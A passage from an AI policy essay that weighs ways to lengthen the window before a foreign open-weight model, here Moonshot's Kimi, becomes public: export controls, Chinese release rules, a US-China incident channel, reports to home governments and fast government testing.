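The EU's rules apply to foreign models on its market, so they could in principle cover Moonshot's. The Commission can fine a provider or order it to withdraw a model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

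Export controls on chips can affect a foreign follower before it trains its model. Under the earlier formula, halving a follower's effective computation would add ln 2 / ln g years to its delay, which is six months if efficiency improves fourfold a year, and about three months at Epoch AI's faster estimate combined with cheaper hardware. Either would be a large gain compared with a gap of about five months. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a follower could devote more of its remaining chips to its main training run or learn more from other companies' models. Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed close to the leaders with about a tenth of the leaders' computation.

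China could lengthen the window more directly by setting conditions on its own developers' releases. Its rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and deal largely with content. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It is too early to know whether these standards will limit the publication of weights. China has a reason to consider such a limit, because its banks and hospitals also use software that criminals could attack with a downloaded model. But open models have helped Chinese companies gain users around the world, and delaying releases would reduce that advantage.

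After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. An incident channel does not lengthen the window, and it is meant for problems that have already happened. The two governments could also use it to warn each other that a dangerous capability is about to become public, but a government that warned early would reveal to its main rival how far ahead its companies were.

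Reports to home governments avoid that difficulty, because neither country has to reveal anything to the other. The idea also has support from researchers in both countries. Clymer and colleagues include researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab as well as American and European organisations, and their recommendations came from a workshop with 20 participants. If both governments required such reports, each would at least know what its own developers were about to release.

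Countries that cannot influence a foreign release can still test the model quickly. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 days after Moonshot first offered the model as a service. A government with testers and hacking ranges ready could use the time before the weights come out, twelve days in this case, to warn defenders. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models it needs for comparison.
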